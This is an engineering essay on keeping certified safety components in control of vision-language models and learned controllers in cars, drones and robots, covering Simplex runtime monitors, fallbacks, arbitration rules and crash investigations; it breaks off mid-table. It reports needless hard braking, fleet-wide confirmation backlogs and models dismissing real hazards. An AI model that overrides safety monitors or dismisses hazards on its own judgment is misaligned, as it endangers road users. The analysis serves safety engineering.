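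According to Reuters, the defect could cause a car to pass a school bus after slowing or stopping for it. That matches what the car did on 12 January, but the NTSB's preliminary report mentions an agent's answer only in that incident. In others, the car may have slowed or stopped and then proceeded without an agent's input. This matters for the remedy, because an update that makes the car better at recognising school buses won't necessarily prevent an agent from dismissing one.

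Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in January that none of the incidents had involved a collision and that the company's cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. In November, the company said it had received no school bus citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). Five human drivers passed the same bus on 12 January, which gives Peña's comparison some support, but testing it would require knowing how many school buses Waymo's cars had waited for properly. Judging the agents would also require knowing how often their answers were right.

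The NTSB's preliminary report gives no probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. A Senate investigation has also raised concerns about how self-driving companies use remote agents, according to School Bus Fleet.

A company could replace the agent with a VLM, which might well answer faster and more accurately. But if the car still drove off after a single unchecked "No", a wrong answer would have the same effect as it did in Austin.

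### Überlingen, July 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo plane collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on the two aircraft. Both carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that works independently of air traffic control. TCAS queries the transponders of nearby aircraft to calculate whether their paths conflict. It first alerts the pilots to the traffic. If the danger persists, it issues a resolution advisory, which is an instruction to climb or descend. Two aircraft on a collision course receive opposite instructions.

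The two planes were at 36,000 feet on crossing courses, and the Swiss controller noticed late. The German accident investigation bureau's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (BFU, 2004) describes what followed. Forty-three seconds before the collision, the controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, as they began to descend, TCAS instructed them to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend.

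The Tupolev's copilot pointed out the TCAS instruction to climb, and the pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller, who could not see the TCAS instructions, told them again to descend. They kept descending, and so did the Boeing, whose crew was following TCAS.

The collision shows that an override can be disastrous even when either instruction would have been safe by itself. A simulation by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, found that the first TCAS instructions would have separated the aircraft safely if both crews had followed them. The controller's instruction came too late to maintain the required separation, but the BFU concluded that it would still have averted the collision if TCAS had not intervened. The controller overruled TCAS by replacing one evasive manoeuvre with another, and neither was more cautious than the other.

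The crews had no consistent rule about which instruction took priority. International procedures left room for pilots' judgement. The TCAS manufacturer's guide described the system as a backup to air traffic control, and the Tupolev's flight manual treated controllers' instructions as more important. But the Boeing operator had based its training on US guidance, which was clear that crews should follow TCAS. The disagreement continued after the accident. DW reported that European officials insisted pilots had to follow TCAS, while Russian officials maintained that pilots should consider both TCAS and the controller before deciding.

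The controller also needed to know what TCAS had told the crews, but no automatic link sent him this information. The Boeing's crew reported their descent by radio 13 seconds before the collision, and he missed the message because another aircraft was calling at the same time. He was working alone at two screens, and maintenance had disabled the visual alert that would have warned him of the conflict about two minutes before he noticed it. Controllers in Karlsruhe got an alert and tried eleven times to phone him, but the maintenance had also cut off the direct telephone lines.

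There had already been a warning in January 2001, when two Japan Airlines aircraft with 677 people on board narrowly missed each other after a controller contradicted TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system (Albright, *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*).

Three months after the Überlingen collision, the BFU recommended that international rules require pilots to follow a resolution advisory regardless of what a controller said before, during or after it. In 2004 it added that pilots should respond at once unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and should never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the advisory. Under these recommendations, a crew advised to climb could decline if climbing would endanger the aircraft, but it could not descend instead. The BFU also recommended work on sending advisories to controllers automatically.

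A controller normally has a much wider view of the traffic than TCAS, but in the last minute that view was less useful than accurate information about one other aircraft. The Swiss radar picture refreshed only every 12 seconds. A general model that supervises a perception stack may similarly understand the scene better than the stack does but respond more slowly to changes in it.

However, TCAS coordinates the movements of two aircraft, so a crew that disobeys it can make the other crew's correct manoeuvre dangerous. A car's perception stack does not usually coordinate with other vehicles, so this argument for giving the stack strict priority is weaker.

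### What the public record leaves out

The investigators' reports on Tempe, Austin and Überlingen don't describe a VLM or VLA overruling a safety-certified component, and neither does Zoox's recall filing. That is poor evidence that it has never happened, because recall documents mostly describe what a car did without explaining which component's output prevailed. If a general model's output had caused a planner to disregard an obstacle, the public description might be only that the car failed to respond to it.

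The Tempe report is far more detailed because Uber gave the NTSB comprehensive data and the investigators spent 20 months on the case. But the Volvo's City Safety system was switched off, so the car's records don't show when it would have braked. Investigators had to use simulations and tests to find out.

The record is also skewed towards overrides that ended badly, because investigators examine fatal crashes but not trips on which a car correctly ignored a plastic bag. These incidents therefore show that overruling a cautious system is sometimes deadly, but not how often it is a mistake. To find out how often, engineers would need records from ordinary trips of what each component recommended, which recommendation took effect and whether it was right. They would also need to keep any disabled safety system running in the background, without access to the brakes, to see when it would have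 braked.

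## How can a trusted system keep the last word over one that cannot be certified?

On the test car in Tempe, only the experimental software could apply the brakes automatically. Control engineers already had a safer way to try out software they did not fully trust, the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s. It is the main form of runtime assurance, in which a trusted fallback takes over from an unverified controller before the machine becomes unsafe.

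### A controller that nobody has to trust

A Simplex system has an unverified high-performance controller, a trusted fallback, a monitor that checks the state of the machine many times a second, and a switching rule that determines when the fallback takes over. The high-performance controller may be a neural network or a whole driving system with a general model inside it. *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2026) traces the design to engineers who wanted to test new controllers on safety-critical machines and upgrade software while it was running.

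Simplex is attractive because engineers have to verify only its simple parts. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends it for this reason, as a way to limit what a learned controller is allowed to do, since fully verifying such a controller is often infeasible. *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) certifies only the recovery mode and leaves the main controller alone as long as a certified switch to that mode remains possible.

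Under this arrangement, the general model can't dismiss a hazard that the monitor has detected. If the monitor measures the distance to anything in the lane, the car brakes for the plastic bag whatever the general model outputs. But the general model can still respond to a hazard that the monitor hasn't detected. If it plans a stop well short of the burning vehicle, the monitor allows the plan, because slowing down in an empty lane breaks none of the monitor's rules.

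### When the switch has to happen

A monitor must intervene before the machine becomes unsafe. A car travelling at 50 km/h five metres from a wall has not hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. Engineers therefore define a subset of the safe states, called the recoverable set, which contains every state from which the fallback can keep the machine safe from then on. The high-performance controller may stay in charge only if every state it could bring about before the fallback takes effect is in the recoverable set.

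For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the calculation is short. If the fallback brakes with deceleration *a*, a car at speed *v* needs a distance of *v*²/(2*a*) to stop. The recoverable set is every combination of speed and distance *d* for which *d* ≥ *v*²/(2*a*). But the monitor checks only at intervals, and brakes take time to act. If *t* is the longest possible time between one check and the moment the brakes act after the next one, the car can travel another *vt* metres first. The fallback must therefore take over as soon as a check finds that

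*d* ≤ *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*).

Suppose the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds and the brakes need another 0.2 seconds, so *t* is 0.3 seconds. The table gives the distance at which the switch must happen on a dry road, where the car can brake at 7 m/s², and on a wet road, where it can brake at only 4 m/s².

| Speed | Distance covered in 0.3 s | Switching distance, dry | Switching distance, wet |
|---|---|---|---|
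| 30 km/h | 2.5 m | 7.5 m | 11.2 m |
| 50 km/h | 4.2 m | 17.9 m | 28.3 m |
| 100 km/h | 8.3 m | 63.4 m | 104.8 m |

These figures are for a car that holds its speed until the brakes act. An untrusted controller might instead be accelerating the car. At 50 km/h, an acceleration of 3 m/s² during those 0.3 seconds adds about two metres to the dry figure.

The fallback also depends on the engineers' assumptions about the road. If the monitor uses the dry-road figure on a wet road, the car starts braking with 13.8 metres left and hits the obstacle at about 33 km/h. Always assuming the worst road conditions would avoid this, but the fallback would then often take over unnecessarily.

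The same arithmetic applies to the Tempe crash. When Uber's software detected the emergency, the car was about 23 metres from the point of impact. At 70 km/h and Uber's braking limit of 7 m/s², it needed 27 metres to stop. The car had left the recoverable set, so no switching rule could have guaranteed a stop in time. A fallback therefore also needs a sensible response, such as braking anyway, for cases that its guarantee doesn't cover.

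Few machines have a recoverable set this simple. Engineers can calculate a cautious approximation in advance, which is quick to check but makes the system switch to the fallback more often than necessary. Alternatively, the machine can calculate the set while it runs. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) explains that this gives the high-performance controller more freedom, but a small on-board computer may not finish the calculation in time.

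### A proof that treats the controller as a black box

Slagel and colleagues, at NASA's Langley Research Center, described the whole arrangement in the language of PVS, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step. They proved a general rule that reduces the safety of a complete Simplex system to three conditions:

- At the start, the machine is safe, and either the monitor's condition for leaving the untrusted controller in charge holds or the machine is in a state the fallback can handle.
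- While the untrusted controller runs between checks, the machine stays safe, and whenever the monitor's condition fails, the machine is in a state the fallback can handle.
- From any such state, the fallback keeps the machine safe for as long as it runs.

They illustrated the rule with a vehicle that starts from rest and must never come within a set distance of a wall. The untrusted controller can command any acceleration up to a limit *A*, and the fallback brakes at the same rate *A*. The vehicle therefore needs at most as much road to stop as it used to gain its speed, so the fallback has to be in control by the halfway point.

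With 100 metres available and an *A* of 4 m/s², for example, a vehicle accelerating fully from rest reaches 20 m/s after 50 metres and needs the other 50 to stop. But if the monitor checks only every half second, the vehicle could pass the 50-metre mark before the next check. The monitor must therefore take over from the untrusted controller if a check finds the vehicle beyond 40.5 metres. Such proofs are useful partly because they can reveal requirements like this, as Slagel and colleagues found when attempting their proof led them to a limit on the time between checks.

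The proof does not depend on how the untrusted controller works. A company could replace the controller with a new neural network every week, and the proof would still hold as long as the acceleration stayed within *A*. That is a large advantage for software that changes as often as a general model does. However, the proof assumes that the monitor measures the vehicle's position and speed correctly, that the brakes always work, and that the only hazard is a wall at a known place. Slagel and colleagues do not address the difficulties of using the design in an industrial system.

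### A pendulum and a rover

Nesti and colleagues built two physical Simplex systems around neural networks. In both, software called a hypervisor divided one computer chip into two isolated parts. The neural network ran on Linux in one part. The monitor and the fallback ran in the other, which alone controlled the motors.

Their first machine was a pole that had to balance upright on a rotating arm. Its state *x* consists of two angles and the speeds at which they change. The team calculated an instability index, *x*ᵀ*Px*, where the matrix *P* defines the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the recoverable set. The index is 0 when the pole is perfectly balanced. When the index reaches 1, a conventional controller takes over, and the network regains control only when the index falls below 0.1. The gap between the two thresholds prevents the controllers from alternating rapidly.

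When someone pushed the pole, the network drove it towards instability. The monitor switched to the conventional controller, which steadied the pole, and the network then resumed control. The monitor also switches whenever the network fails to deliver a fresh output on time. A general model whose response times vary would need the same check on timing.

This demonstration falls slightly short of a guarantee. One bad command could in principle carry the pole out of the recoverable set before the next check, so the monitor ought to predict the state one step ahead. Nesti and colleagues left out this prediction because their ellipsoid was a cautious estimate and the problem never arose. They also simulated states sampled from the edge of the ellipsoid, varying the pendulum's properties by 5%, and the conventional controller recovered from every one. They acknowledge that such sampling can't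 provide certainty.

Their other machine was a wheeled rover that drove itself along a corridor. Its monitor used only lidar, because lidar measures distance directly and doesn't need a learned component to interpret the data. As the rover neared an obstacle, the fallback limited its speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and finally stopped it until a person approved a restart. The team drove the rover at a wall at close to its top speed of 3 m/s, and it stopped in time. When they threw a cardboard box in front of it, the system triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds, or one lidar cycle. In a simulated cyberattack that doubled the network's speed commands, the limits slowed the rover in the bends, and it reached the end of the corridor without a collision.

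The monitor raised no false alarms and missed no obstacles, but these were short runs in one laboratory's corridors. The wheels slipped on the floor, so the team sized the safety zones by experiment. They kept the side zones small because larger ones would have stopped the rover repeatedly in a corridor two metres wide. A car company would face the same choice in a narrow street, where a small zone might not be enough at a car's speed.

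### Hazards that the monitor can't detect

A Simplex guarantee covers only the hazards that the monitor can detect. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier design, Perception Simplex, that makes this limit explicit. Perception Simplex's safety layer uses a lidar detector without machine learning. The detector provably detects an obstacle of height *y* at distance *x* whenever *y* ≥ *kx* + *b*, where *k* and *b* depend on the lidar and the detector's settings. More distant obstacles must therefore be taller for the guarantee to cover them.

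This formula and the stopping distance together give the highest speed at which the car is guaranteed to stop in time. Suppose *k* is 0.02 and *b* is 0.1 metres. The detector is then certain to find a 90-centimetre-tall obstacle at 40 metres, so the car in the earlier example could drive at up to 78 km/h on a dry road. For a 30-centimetre-tall obstacle, the distance falls to 10 metres and the top speed to 36 km/h. Someone has to decide the smallest obstacle the car must be able to stop for, and that decision affects safety as much as the proof does.

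The guarantee also holds only if the sensors work and obstacles stand still or move away from the car, so it doesn't cover a child who runs into the road. It doesn't cover the burning vehicle either, because the detector establishes only whether an obstacle exists. A better proof wouldn't change this, because the problem is what the monitor measures.

Bansal and colleagues tested the design in a driving simulator by making a learned driving model miss a parked obstacle. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the learned model crashed in all ten runs by itself, and adding the safety layer prevented every crash. When the obstacle was in the next lane, the learned model safely finished all ten routes by itself. With the safety layer, which could only order a full stop, the car finished only one.

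To reduce these needless stops, they gave the safety layer the lane lines that the learned model had detected. The safety layer then braked hard only for obstacles in the car's own lane and released the throttle for those in the next lane. The car finished seven out of ten routes, still without a crash.

The improvement makes the trusted part depend on the untrusted one. Bansal and colleagues prove that the original guarantee still holds if only the obstacle detector fails. If lane detection fails too, the risk of an accident can be higher than when the safety layer ignored the lanes. They argue that a car with wrong lane lines is in danger anyway, because it may drift into oncoming traffic. That is true of a lasting error, but if a lane line shifts for a moment just as the car approaches an obstacle, the stricter original would brake and the new version might not.

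Another of their changes carries less risk. Before braking, the safety layer sends the planner the obstacle's location and requests a new plan, which gives the planner a chance to find something better than an emergency stop. The safety layer checks that plan too and brakes if it is unsafe, so the trusted part still makes the final decision. In a separate simulation, cars with this feature completed 29 of 39 runs in which an obstacle blocked their lane.

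*Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) points out that a Simplex arrangement doesn't by itself give a system an ASIL rating or show that its parts are independent. If the monitor and the main controller share a sensor, a power supply or a processor, one fault could disable both.

### When stopping is dangerous

Most of these fallbacks end by stopping the machine. That is reasonable for a rover in a corridor, but a stationary car on a motorway is a hazard to everyone behind it. In Las Vegas, the Zoox robotaxi stopped inside the fire scene and then reversed with help from a remote operator.

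Aircraft need other fallbacks. In *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, Slagel, White and colleagues apply NASA's framework to drones. When one drone follows another too closely, the fallback slows it to a minimum speed. When an intruder approaches head-on, the fallback moves the drone sideways until the two have passed, then returns control to the untrusted controller. The fallback for a fixed-wing aircraft about to leave its permitted airspace is to turn back.

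Cutting a robot's power may make it drop its load or fall over, according to *Physical AI* (2026), so engineers have to work out a suitable fallback for each machine. Locking the joints can work well for a robot arm. In *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026), a VLA controlled an arm while the researchers introduced faults. With no protective stop, the arm left its safe region in 83 of 180 faulty runs. Stopping the arm when the monitor raises an alarm keeps a faulty policy from moving it further, but also ends the task. To get the arm to finish its work again, the researchers had to correct the VLA's outputs.

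Some designs therefore provide several fallbacks in order. In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026), the robot first tries to stop safely. If that fails, it returns to the last state from which it had a safe way forward, then searches a wider set of options for a new plan, and finally asks a person to take over. The paper recommends that developers report how often a robot uses each fallback alongside its collision rate, which would reveal robots like the simulated rover that Gemma 4 kept stopping.

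A better fallback is also harder to certify. A car that only brakes in its lane has to measure the distance to the obstacle ahead, while one that pulls over has to detect whether there is a hard shoulder, whether it is empty and whether anybody is overtaking on that side. The recoverable set then shrinks to states from which the car can reach the shoulder, and the trusted part needs much of the perception that the Simplex design was meant to let engineers leave uncertified.

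### Switching too early and for too long

A monitor can also take control from a controller that was about to solve the problem. This does more harm if the fallback then stays in control. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) identifies the lack of a way back to the high-performance controller as a weakness of the traditional Simplex design.

*Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy* (Shojaei, 2026) shows how much can be lost by latching. In simulation, a learned controller had to steer a spacecraft with faulty actuators, the devices that turn it. The controller identified the fault from the spacecraft's movements and compensated for it. It recovered from 97.8% of faults in which an actuator pushed the wrong way and 94.4% of those in which one pushed too hard or too weakly. A conventional controller that took no account of faults recovered from none.

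But a spacecraft may behave badly while its controller is still diagnosing a fault, and a monitor that latches into a safe mode interrupts the recovery. Shojaei found that such a monitor could suppress even a capable controller, and added a recovery deadline, so that the fallback takes over only if the controller hasn't recovered within the time successful recoveries normally take. The learned controller then kept control 94.5% of the time, and the monitor still caught cases in which the controller failed to recover.

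Shojaei set the deadline with a statistical method called split conformal prediction. The method uses recovery times from test runs to choose a deadline that a set share of them, such as 95%, would meet. New runs will meet it about as often if they resemble the test runs. That condition matters here because the controller did much worse on faults outside its training range. Even after retraining, it recovered from only 57% to 67% of them.

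The machine also has to remain recoverable until the deadline passes. A spacecraft far from any obstacle may have minutes to spare. According to the table, a car travelling at 50 km/h with an obstacle 20 metres ahead has only about two metres, or 0.15 seconds, to spare. The extra waiting time that helps the spacecraft's controller would cause the car to crash.

Shojaei's spacecraft also has a small language model that turns written orders into formal commands. The software restricts the model's output so that every command is valid in form, but when orders used unfamiliar wording, only 38% of the commands exactly matched the intended ones. Further training raised this to 48%. The runtime monitor can block a command that would break one of its safety rules, but a safe command that differs from what the operator meant will get through.

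### What to do while a slow model is working

If a general model takes 1.1 seconds to recognise a hazard, a car at 50 km/h travels about 15 metres in that time and needs 29 metres in total to stop on a dry road, without counting any delay in the brakes. The quickest general model in the PeSOTIF comparison took about five seconds per image, during which the car would travel 69 metres. A model that slow can't serve as the monitor in a Simplex system, but it might still choose between fallbacks if something faster keeps the machine safe in the meantime.

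*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes AESOP, a three-part design for keeping a trusted system in final control of one that cannot be certified.

A fast detector checks for anything unusual by turning a description of the scene into an embedding and comparing it with embeddings stored from ordinary operation. It raises an alarm if the scene is less familiar than 95% of the ordinary ones. It doesn't determine whether the unusual thing is dangerous.

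The alarm triggers a slow language model, which receives the description and a short list of options. For a delivery drone, these might be to continue, land in a field or land in a car park. The model reasons about the scene in writing and picks an option.

The planner must keep those options open until the answer arrives. During normal flight, it continually calculates one route to the destination and a recovery route to each emergency landing place. It requires all the recovery routes to be identical for the first *K* time steps, where *K* is the longest time the language model may take. When the alarm sounds, the drone follows this shared stretch, and at the end of it can still reach every landing place on the list. In practice, the drone usually slows down while it waits.

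Slowing down would help a car even more. Suppose a model needs 1.5 seconds to answer. A car that continues at 50 km/h while it waits and then brakes at 7 m/s² stops after 34.6 metres. If it brakes gently at 3 m/s² during the wait and then at 7 m/s², it stops after 23.8 metres. If the alarm turns out to be harmless, the car has lost only a little time.

In one simulated flight, the fast detector took 0.053 seconds to flag an unidentified flying object, and the language model answered after 1.3 seconds, within its limit of 1.5 seconds. In all 500 simulated scenarios, the drone reached the landing place that the language model had chosen. A planner that kept recovery routes available but did not account for the model's delay succeeded in 23% of scenarios, and one that looked for a recovery route only after the danger was clear succeeded in 15%.

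The perfect score measures whether the drone could carry out the model's choice, not whether the choice was right. In a separate test on written flight scenarios, GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning ordered a fallback for 89% of the dangerous anomalies and would have told the drone to carry on in the other 11%. It also ordered a fallback for 10% of the harmless anomalies. Current models would probably do better, but the planner cannot correct a wrong answer.

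The guarantee also fails if the answer comes late. When Sinha and colleagues measured response times on a real drone's computer, GPT-4 took an average of 18.9 seconds to reason and answer over the internet. For their flights, they used the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, which took 3.1 seconds. They left open what the drone should do when time runs out.

Finally, the system depends on the fast detector, because a hazard it misses never reaches the language model. On simulated driving scenes, the best version caught 95% of the anomalies with false alarms on 5% of ordinary scenes, but the team had given it a correct list of the objects in view. A version that worked directly from camera images with CLIP caught 86% at the same false-alarm rate. When its stored experience excluded the routes where the anomalies appeared, it raised false alarms on 57% of ordinary scenes, mostly because the streets looked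 new.

Later work has concentrated on whether an alarm comes early enough to be useful. According to *RESCUE* (2026), PREFAIL, a system for robots that lift and place objects, estimates the last moment at which an intervention could still prevent a failure. Another system, AEGIS, passes control to a stronger policy only when the robot seems to need it. *RESCUE* compares when monitors for VLA-driven robots raise alarms with the last moment at which the robots could still recover. That moment depends on how the robot can respond, so the same alarm may be early enough for a robot that only has to let go of an object but too late for one that has to restart the task.

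## Should a general model be allowed to dismiss a hazard, or only to add one?

Engineers can keep a general model from dismissing hazards without building a Simplex system. They can adopt an asymmetric arbitration rule, which lets the general model make the machine more cautious than the perception stack alone would, but doesn't let it cancel a hazard the stack has detected.

A rule that the general model may only add hazards is easy to enforce. If *D* is the set of hazards the stack reports and *G* is the set the general model reports, the planner receives *D* ∪ *G*, which contains everything in either set. Every hazard in *D* reaches the planner whatever the general model does, so engineers don't need to measure how often the model would wrongly dismiss one. If the model crashes or answers too late, *G* is empty and the car drives as it would have without the model. Greer and colleagues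 suggest this kind of role for their CLIP hazard score, as a "screening layer".

If the rule had also applied to conventional software and people, it would have forbidden the one-second brake suppression in Tempe and the remote agent's "No" in Austin.

### What each error costs

The main argument for the rule compares the expected harm from dismissing a hazard with that from adding one. Suppose, for illustration, that missing a real hazard does 1,000 times as much harm as a needless stop, and that stopping for a real hazard does none. Suppose also that the two systems' errors are independent given the truth, so that, for example, the general model is no more likely to miss a real hazard that the detector missed than one it caught.

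If the detector reports an obstacle 10,000 times, and the odds are 9 to 1 that each obstacle is real, then 9,000 are real and 1,000 are false alarms. A general model that correctly dismisses 90% of the false alarms prevents 900 needless stops. One wrongly dismissed hazard is as bad as 1,000 needless stops, so the model does more harm than good if it wrongly dismisses even one of the 9,000 real obstacles. It breaks even if it wrongly dismisses 0.9 of the 9,000, or 1 in every 10,000 real obstacles.

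Now suppose the detector reports nothing at 10 million moments, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of containing a hazard. About 100 of them will contain one. A general model that catches 80% of these hazards prevents 80 misses, which justifies up to 80,000 needless stops. It can therefore raise a false alarm in up to 0.8% of the harmless moments.

Suppose a miss is *R* times as bad as a needless stop, and the odds of a real hazard before consulting the general model are *O*. If the model correctly dismisses a share *c* of false reports, letting it dismiss hazards is worthwhile only if it wrongly dismisses less than *c*/(*RO*) of the real ones. If it catches a share *h* of the hazards the detector missed, letting it add hazards is worthwhile only if its false-alarm rate is below *hRO*.

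The table shows how the two limits change with the cost ratio when everything else stays the same.

| Cost of a miss, in needless stops | Limit on wrongful dismissals | Limit on false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 0.08% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.001% | 8% |

At a ratio of 100, a model must be slightly more accurate to add hazards than to dismiss them. The asymmetric rule therefore doesn't minimise expected loss for every machine. The operator of a slow, light robot that can bump into things without harm might reasonably let a general model dismiss obstacles.

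The limits also depend on how reliable the detector's reports are. If only one report in ten were of a real obstacle, the model could wrongly dismiss up to 0.81% of real obstacles, 81 times as many as before. So there is a stronger case for questioning a faint detection from one camera than for questioning an obstacle that camera, lidar and radar have all confirmed.

At a false-alarm rate of 0.8%, a model that checked the road once a second would stop the car needlessly about 29 times an hour. This breaks even only because the detector, at odds of 1 in 100,000 per second, misses a hazard every 28 hours, which is far too often for a car with no driver. If the detector missed one hazard in 10,000 hours, the same model could cause at most one needless stop every 12.5 hours and still break even.

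### Can general models stay within the limits?

De Curtò and colleagues combined the votes of two small VLMs on whether the vehicle ahead was dangerously close. The pair caught 95.8% of the dangerous frames but raised false alarms on 5% of the safe ones, about five times the illustrative limit of 0.96% for that catch rate.

The team then let the pair abstain when its votes were tied, leaving those frames to a conventional controller. On the 82% of frames it still decided, the pair raised no false alarms and caught 94.6% of the dangerous ones. This is encouraging, but the published rates imply the test contained only about 60 safe frames, too few to establish a false-alarm rate below 1%.

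Other general models have raised far more false alarms. *Better Safe Than Sorry?* (Choi, Lee and Song, 2025) paired pictures of emergencies with similar-looking pictures of harmless scenes. The models recognised 70% to 100% of the real emergencies but also judged 31% to 96% of the harmless scenes dangerous. Larger models made the same kind of mistake, and ten scenarios misled every model. The conference version covers 17 models and 100 pairs. Because the researchers chose the harmless pictures to resemble emergencies, the false-alarm rate on an ordinary drive should be much lower.

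*Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026) reports that general models also flagged more rule violations than experts did in a collection of construction-site images. It attributes such false alarms to the models relying on which things usually appear together and neglecting where they are in the picture. Such a model may flag a worker and an excavator as a hazard even when they are well apart.

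Despite this tendency to overreact, there is evidence that a general model would also dismiss real hazards. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) lists both phantom braking and undetected pedestrians among the possible results of errors by driving VLAs.

A model can recognise a hazard and still judge the scene safe. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) tested three VLMs on 60 pairs of images. The models correctly answered a question about what the images showed for 48 to 51 of the pairs, but gave the right safety verdict on both images for only 15 to 28. In 61 of the 78 cases where a model judged an unsafe image safe, it had correctly answered the question about the contents. A model that is allowed to dismiss hazards therefore needs to be tested on more than whether it can recognise an obstacle.

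Asking the model again may not help much. If the model wrongly reports an object absent 1% of the time, two independent looks would both be wrong once in 10,000 times, which just meets the limit. But Shrote, Kannapiran and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Is Not Ground Truth*, found that repeated looks often reproduce the same mistake. They used a four-legged robot that stored the locations of objects it had seen, and asked a VLM whether each one was still there. The VLM's miss rate varied widely between objects. In some matched experiments, the record of "not there" answers was identical whether the object was present or had been removed. Changing the viewpoint or rewording the question didn't resolve the ambiguity.

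The robot therefore keeps its memory of an object it can no longer find, so that the memory can regain its influence if the robot sees the object again. A car could similarly keep a doubtful obstacle on its object list and approach slowly until its sensors had a better view.

None of these tests comes close to showing a wrongful-dismissal rate as low as 1 in 10,000, which would take about 30,000 trials on real hazards with no errors.

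### What needless stops can do

The calculation treats the harm from a needless stop as small and fixed, but some stops injure people. According to NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025), hard braking by Zoox's driving system contributed to four collisions, three of which caused injuries. All four involved a vulnerable road user, a category that includes cyclists and motorcyclists. Zoox acknowledged that its software "may have reacted over-cautiously and braked unnecessarily hard" and recalled 258 vehicles in March 2025, after updating the software.

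The recalled cars might brake hard unexpectedly, for example when a cyclist enters a nearby crosswalk or a motorcyclist approaches quickly from behind (NHTSA, 2025). Braking hard in front of a motorcyclist makes a collision more likely, even if it reduces the risk of hitting something ahead. A rule that lets a general model make the car "more cautious" can therefore still let it cause a crash. An invented obstacle could do similar harm by making the car swerve.

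Needless stops also do more harm when many cars make them at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation before proceeding. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and made so many confirmation requests that a backlog built up. Some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion, and Waymo suspended its service.

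The company had introduced the checks "out of an abundance of caution" when its fleet was smaller. One check takes a few seconds, but hundreds at once can block a city's streets. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis in the city, and hundreds of stationary cars could obstruct emergency services in a fire or an earthquake. A general model serving a whole fleet could also block streets by raising the same false alarm in every car that encountered an unfamiliar situation.

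Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about power cuts, so that they would cross dark junctions more decisively. This used wider context to make the cars less cautious, which the asymmetric rule would not let a general model do.

Both errors can occur in the same fleets. According to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*, the agency's July 2026 letter about robotaxis that drove into emergency scenes also described driverless cars that had blocked ambulances and firefighters.

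Engineers can make false alarms less disruptive by limiting how strongly the car responds to alarms. Suppose a general model's alarm only makes the car slow down gently, and that this is a tenth as disruptive as a stop. If the benefit stayed the same, the model could raise ten times as many false alarms before the disruption outweighed it. But slowing gently prevents fewer collisions, especially with something close by, so the benefit usually shrinks.

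### Correcting the detector with a closer look

Under the asymmetric rule, the detector's false alarms remain. In the example with 10,000 reports, the car stops for all 1,000 false ones, however confident the general model is that they are bags. A more accurate specialised detector could remove some of them without letting the general model dismiss hazards.

Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Check Your Blind Spots*, have one detector search a low-resolution copy of the camera image, and a second detector re-examine selected parts at higher resolution. The software selects two kinds of region:

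- It selects the detections that the current action depends on. In one example, the car was about to slow down for a truck. A closer look showed that the gap was closing more slowly than the first estimate had suggested, so the car kept its speed.
- It also selects places where an undetected object would change the action. To find them, it adds imaginary objects to the planner's list and checks whether the planner would respond.

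The process repeats until no new region needs checking. On three driving datasets, the method produced the same action as a full high-resolution search on 97.5% to 98.7% of frames, using about a quarter of the pixels. It also caused less false braking than shrinking the whole image to the same number of pixels.

Pham and colleagues prove that, for a certain kind of braking controller, the two actions always match if the second detector gives the same results on part of an image as on the whole, and if the selected regions cover every relevant object. Real images meet these conditions only approximately. The proof also treats the high-resolution detector's output as correct, so a car would still brake for a bag that looked like a solid obstacle at high resolution.

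The same selection could be useful with a general model. A car about to brake could send the model only the one or two detections that triggered the braking, which would give a slow model much less to process.

### VeriFuse

In September 2026, Lin and colleagues presented VeriFuse, which lets a VLM dismiss some detected objects but not others. VeriFuse combines a car's detections with those of a roadside unit, a set of sensors mounted high enough to see past a truck that blocks the car's view. The car and the roadside unit each use their own lidar detector to find vehicles. One may report an object that the other doesn't, or both may report the same object in slightly different places.

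VeriFuse first pairs the boxes that probably belong to the same object, using their overlap, distance from each other and recent movement. An object that only the car detected skips the VLM and stays on the list unchanged.

For every other object, the software prepares up to 16 candidate boxes. They include the original boxes, copies with small changes to their position, size or heading, and blends of the car's box with the roadside unit's. The VLM, an unmodified Qwen3-VL-8B, sees the candidates drawn on a view of the lidar points from above, along with sections of the camera images. It must then choose one of three actions:

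- SELECT accepts one of the candidates.
- REFINE corrects a candidate when the object appears to be real but no box fits it well enough.
- REJECT removes the object when the evidence doesn't support it.

The VLM's authority depends on which detector reported the object.

| Detected by | Actions open to the VLM | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Car only | None | Keep the car's box |
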